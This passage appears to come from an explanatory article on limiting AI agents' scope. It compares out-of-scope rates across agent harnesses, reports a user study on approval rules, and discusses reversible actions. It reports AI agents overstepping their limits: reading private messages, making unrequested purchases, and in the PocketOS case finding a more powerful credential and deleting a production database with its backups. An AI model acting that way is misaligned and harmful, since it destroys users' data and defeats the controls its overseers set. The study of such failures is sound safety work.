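Sonnet went out of scope 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Agents in OpenHands also completed more of their tasks (74.8%, compared with 69.9% in Claude Code), so they didn't stay in scope by doing less.

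Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each harness controls the agent's actions. However, they ran the tests with the approval gates disabled, so the results don't show how many actions a person would have refused. The harnesses also differ in system prompts, tools and context management, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

Differences in test conditions explain little of the gap. OpenHands had ten minutes per run and the others had five, and Qu and colleagues dropped OpenHands runs that still timed out, including 12 for GLM-4.6. If all 12 had gone out of scope, GLM-4.6's rate in OpenHands would have been 6.8%, still about half its rate in Claude Code. The false alarms in the study's scoring came from a type of scenario that never triggered in OpenHands but often did in Claude Code when the benchmark was repeated. Only 15 of the 500 scenarios were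 of this type, so they could add at most three percentage points to the gap.

It's less clear that OpenHands is safer in general. On cleanup tasks in the repeat, agents exceeded their scope in 20% of OpenHands runs and 8% of Claude Code runs. There were only 25 such scenarios, so this reversal could be due to chance. But the highest rate in *SNARE* also came from OpenHands, so the 1.1% figure alone isn't enough reason for a developer to choose a harness.

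### What people approve

Holding each action until the user answers ensures that none runs without her approval, but she may not understand what she is approving. The approval request should therefore list the emails' senders and subjects, taken from the mail server, because the model's description, such as "40 old newsletters", could be wrong.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people use such controls. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

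One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person |
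|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approving everything and 14.5 points lower than with the model's review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

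The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while people who were asked about every action approved 40%. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under their own rules.

The 67% is partly a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see those requests. But selection doesn't explain everything, because the assistant read private messages for 54% of all 35 people who wrote rules, including the two whose rules allowed it automatically, against 35% of those who approved every action. Yan's study can't show why. Perhaps people who had already written rules felt they had been careful enough.

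It's also debatable whether an action is overreach once the user has agreed to it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many real users would welcome one. But some approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an example before the task and later received a request for that same action. Participants approved 24 of these requests.

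The study used a short simulation that involved no real money or data. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group that wrote rules, although the result was similar among the original, randomly assigned participants. The three designs differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't establish that writing rules makes people careless. The results do show that how well an "ask" rule protects users depends on how they answer. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked both unrequested readings without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

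The reviewing model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so a person had approved each one that went ahead. This result is encouraging for automatic review, but it comes from one fixed set of decisions about 18 actions. A model did less well when Yan had it sort real tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered. A rule can therefore fail in much the same way as a prompt if a model decides when the rule applies.

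Asking for approval also takes time. People who approved every action took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, approving the deletion of 400 newsletters one by one would take 53 minutes. The email assistant could show the whole list and ask once, but the user would then be unlikely to examine all 400.

### Making actions reversible

If the email assistant moves messages to the trash instead of deleting them, the user can undo its mistakes. Unlike a rule, this doesn't require her to foresee them. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she has to notice what is missing within that time. A list of everything the assistant has moved would make her more likely to notice.

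The agent must also be unable to destroy whatever is needed to recover from its mistakes. An assistant that can empty the trash can make its mistakes permanent. In the PocketOS case, deleting the data also deleted the recent backups stored with it. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping unalterable backups that the agent can't access with its credentials.

Accounts differ on how much PocketOS lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. A press report held by the AI Incident Database says months of data were wiped out. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, the company first fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Railway later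 restored the lost data from backups kept elsewhere. The first two accounts probably describe the situation before that recovery. Customers still went without reservation records they needed over a weekend.

Some actions can't be undone. The assistant can't recall an email once the recipient has read it, or take back private information it has passed on. Yan suggests a short countdown before sending, during which the user can cancel. This avoids asking for confirmation every time, but it protects users only if they are watching.

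### When limits get in the way

The agencies recommend sorting actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse them, then choosing safeguards to match. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. For the email assistant, that might lead to the following limits.

| Action | Limit | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Read and search | The harness refuses folders she has marked private | The assistant can't find a lease she filed there |
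| Archive or move to trash | Code checks each message against the list she approved | One approval per batch, which she may not read closely |
| Send | She approves each message, with its full text and recipient | An interruption every time |
| Delete permanently | No tool and no credential | She empties the trash herself |

The limits in this table would make some requests impossible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports limits outside the model, but its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* warns that restricting an agent's scope can make it less useful. Permissions that last for a single task are a particular problem for recurring jobs. An assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day needs either standing access or a new approval each morning. The Forum also warns that people may click through approvals without reading them, which gives an "illusion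 of oversight". Yan's session was too short to show how quickly that happens, since nobody answered more than 18 requests.

The government guidance would reduce usefulness more, because it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out most email assistants, because an ordinary inbox contains medical letters and tax notices. The agencies were writing mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a failure can affect many people. Someone using an agent to sort her own newsletters might reasonably accept more risk.

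A tight limit can also lead an agent to look for a way around it. The trouble at PocketOS began when a credential didn't work and the agent then found a more powerful one. Narrowing one credential therefore helps little if the agent can find a broader one in a nearby file.

Even when a developer follows the advice to grant only what the task needs, a person must still weigh privacy against reliability, because no credential or check can settle that choice. If the user has forgotten where she put the plumber's invoice, the assistant may need to search every folder, so the smallest permission that guarantees success is access to the whole mailbox. If the developer limits the search to the inbox, the assistant can't read her private folders, but it will sometimes fail to find the invoice.
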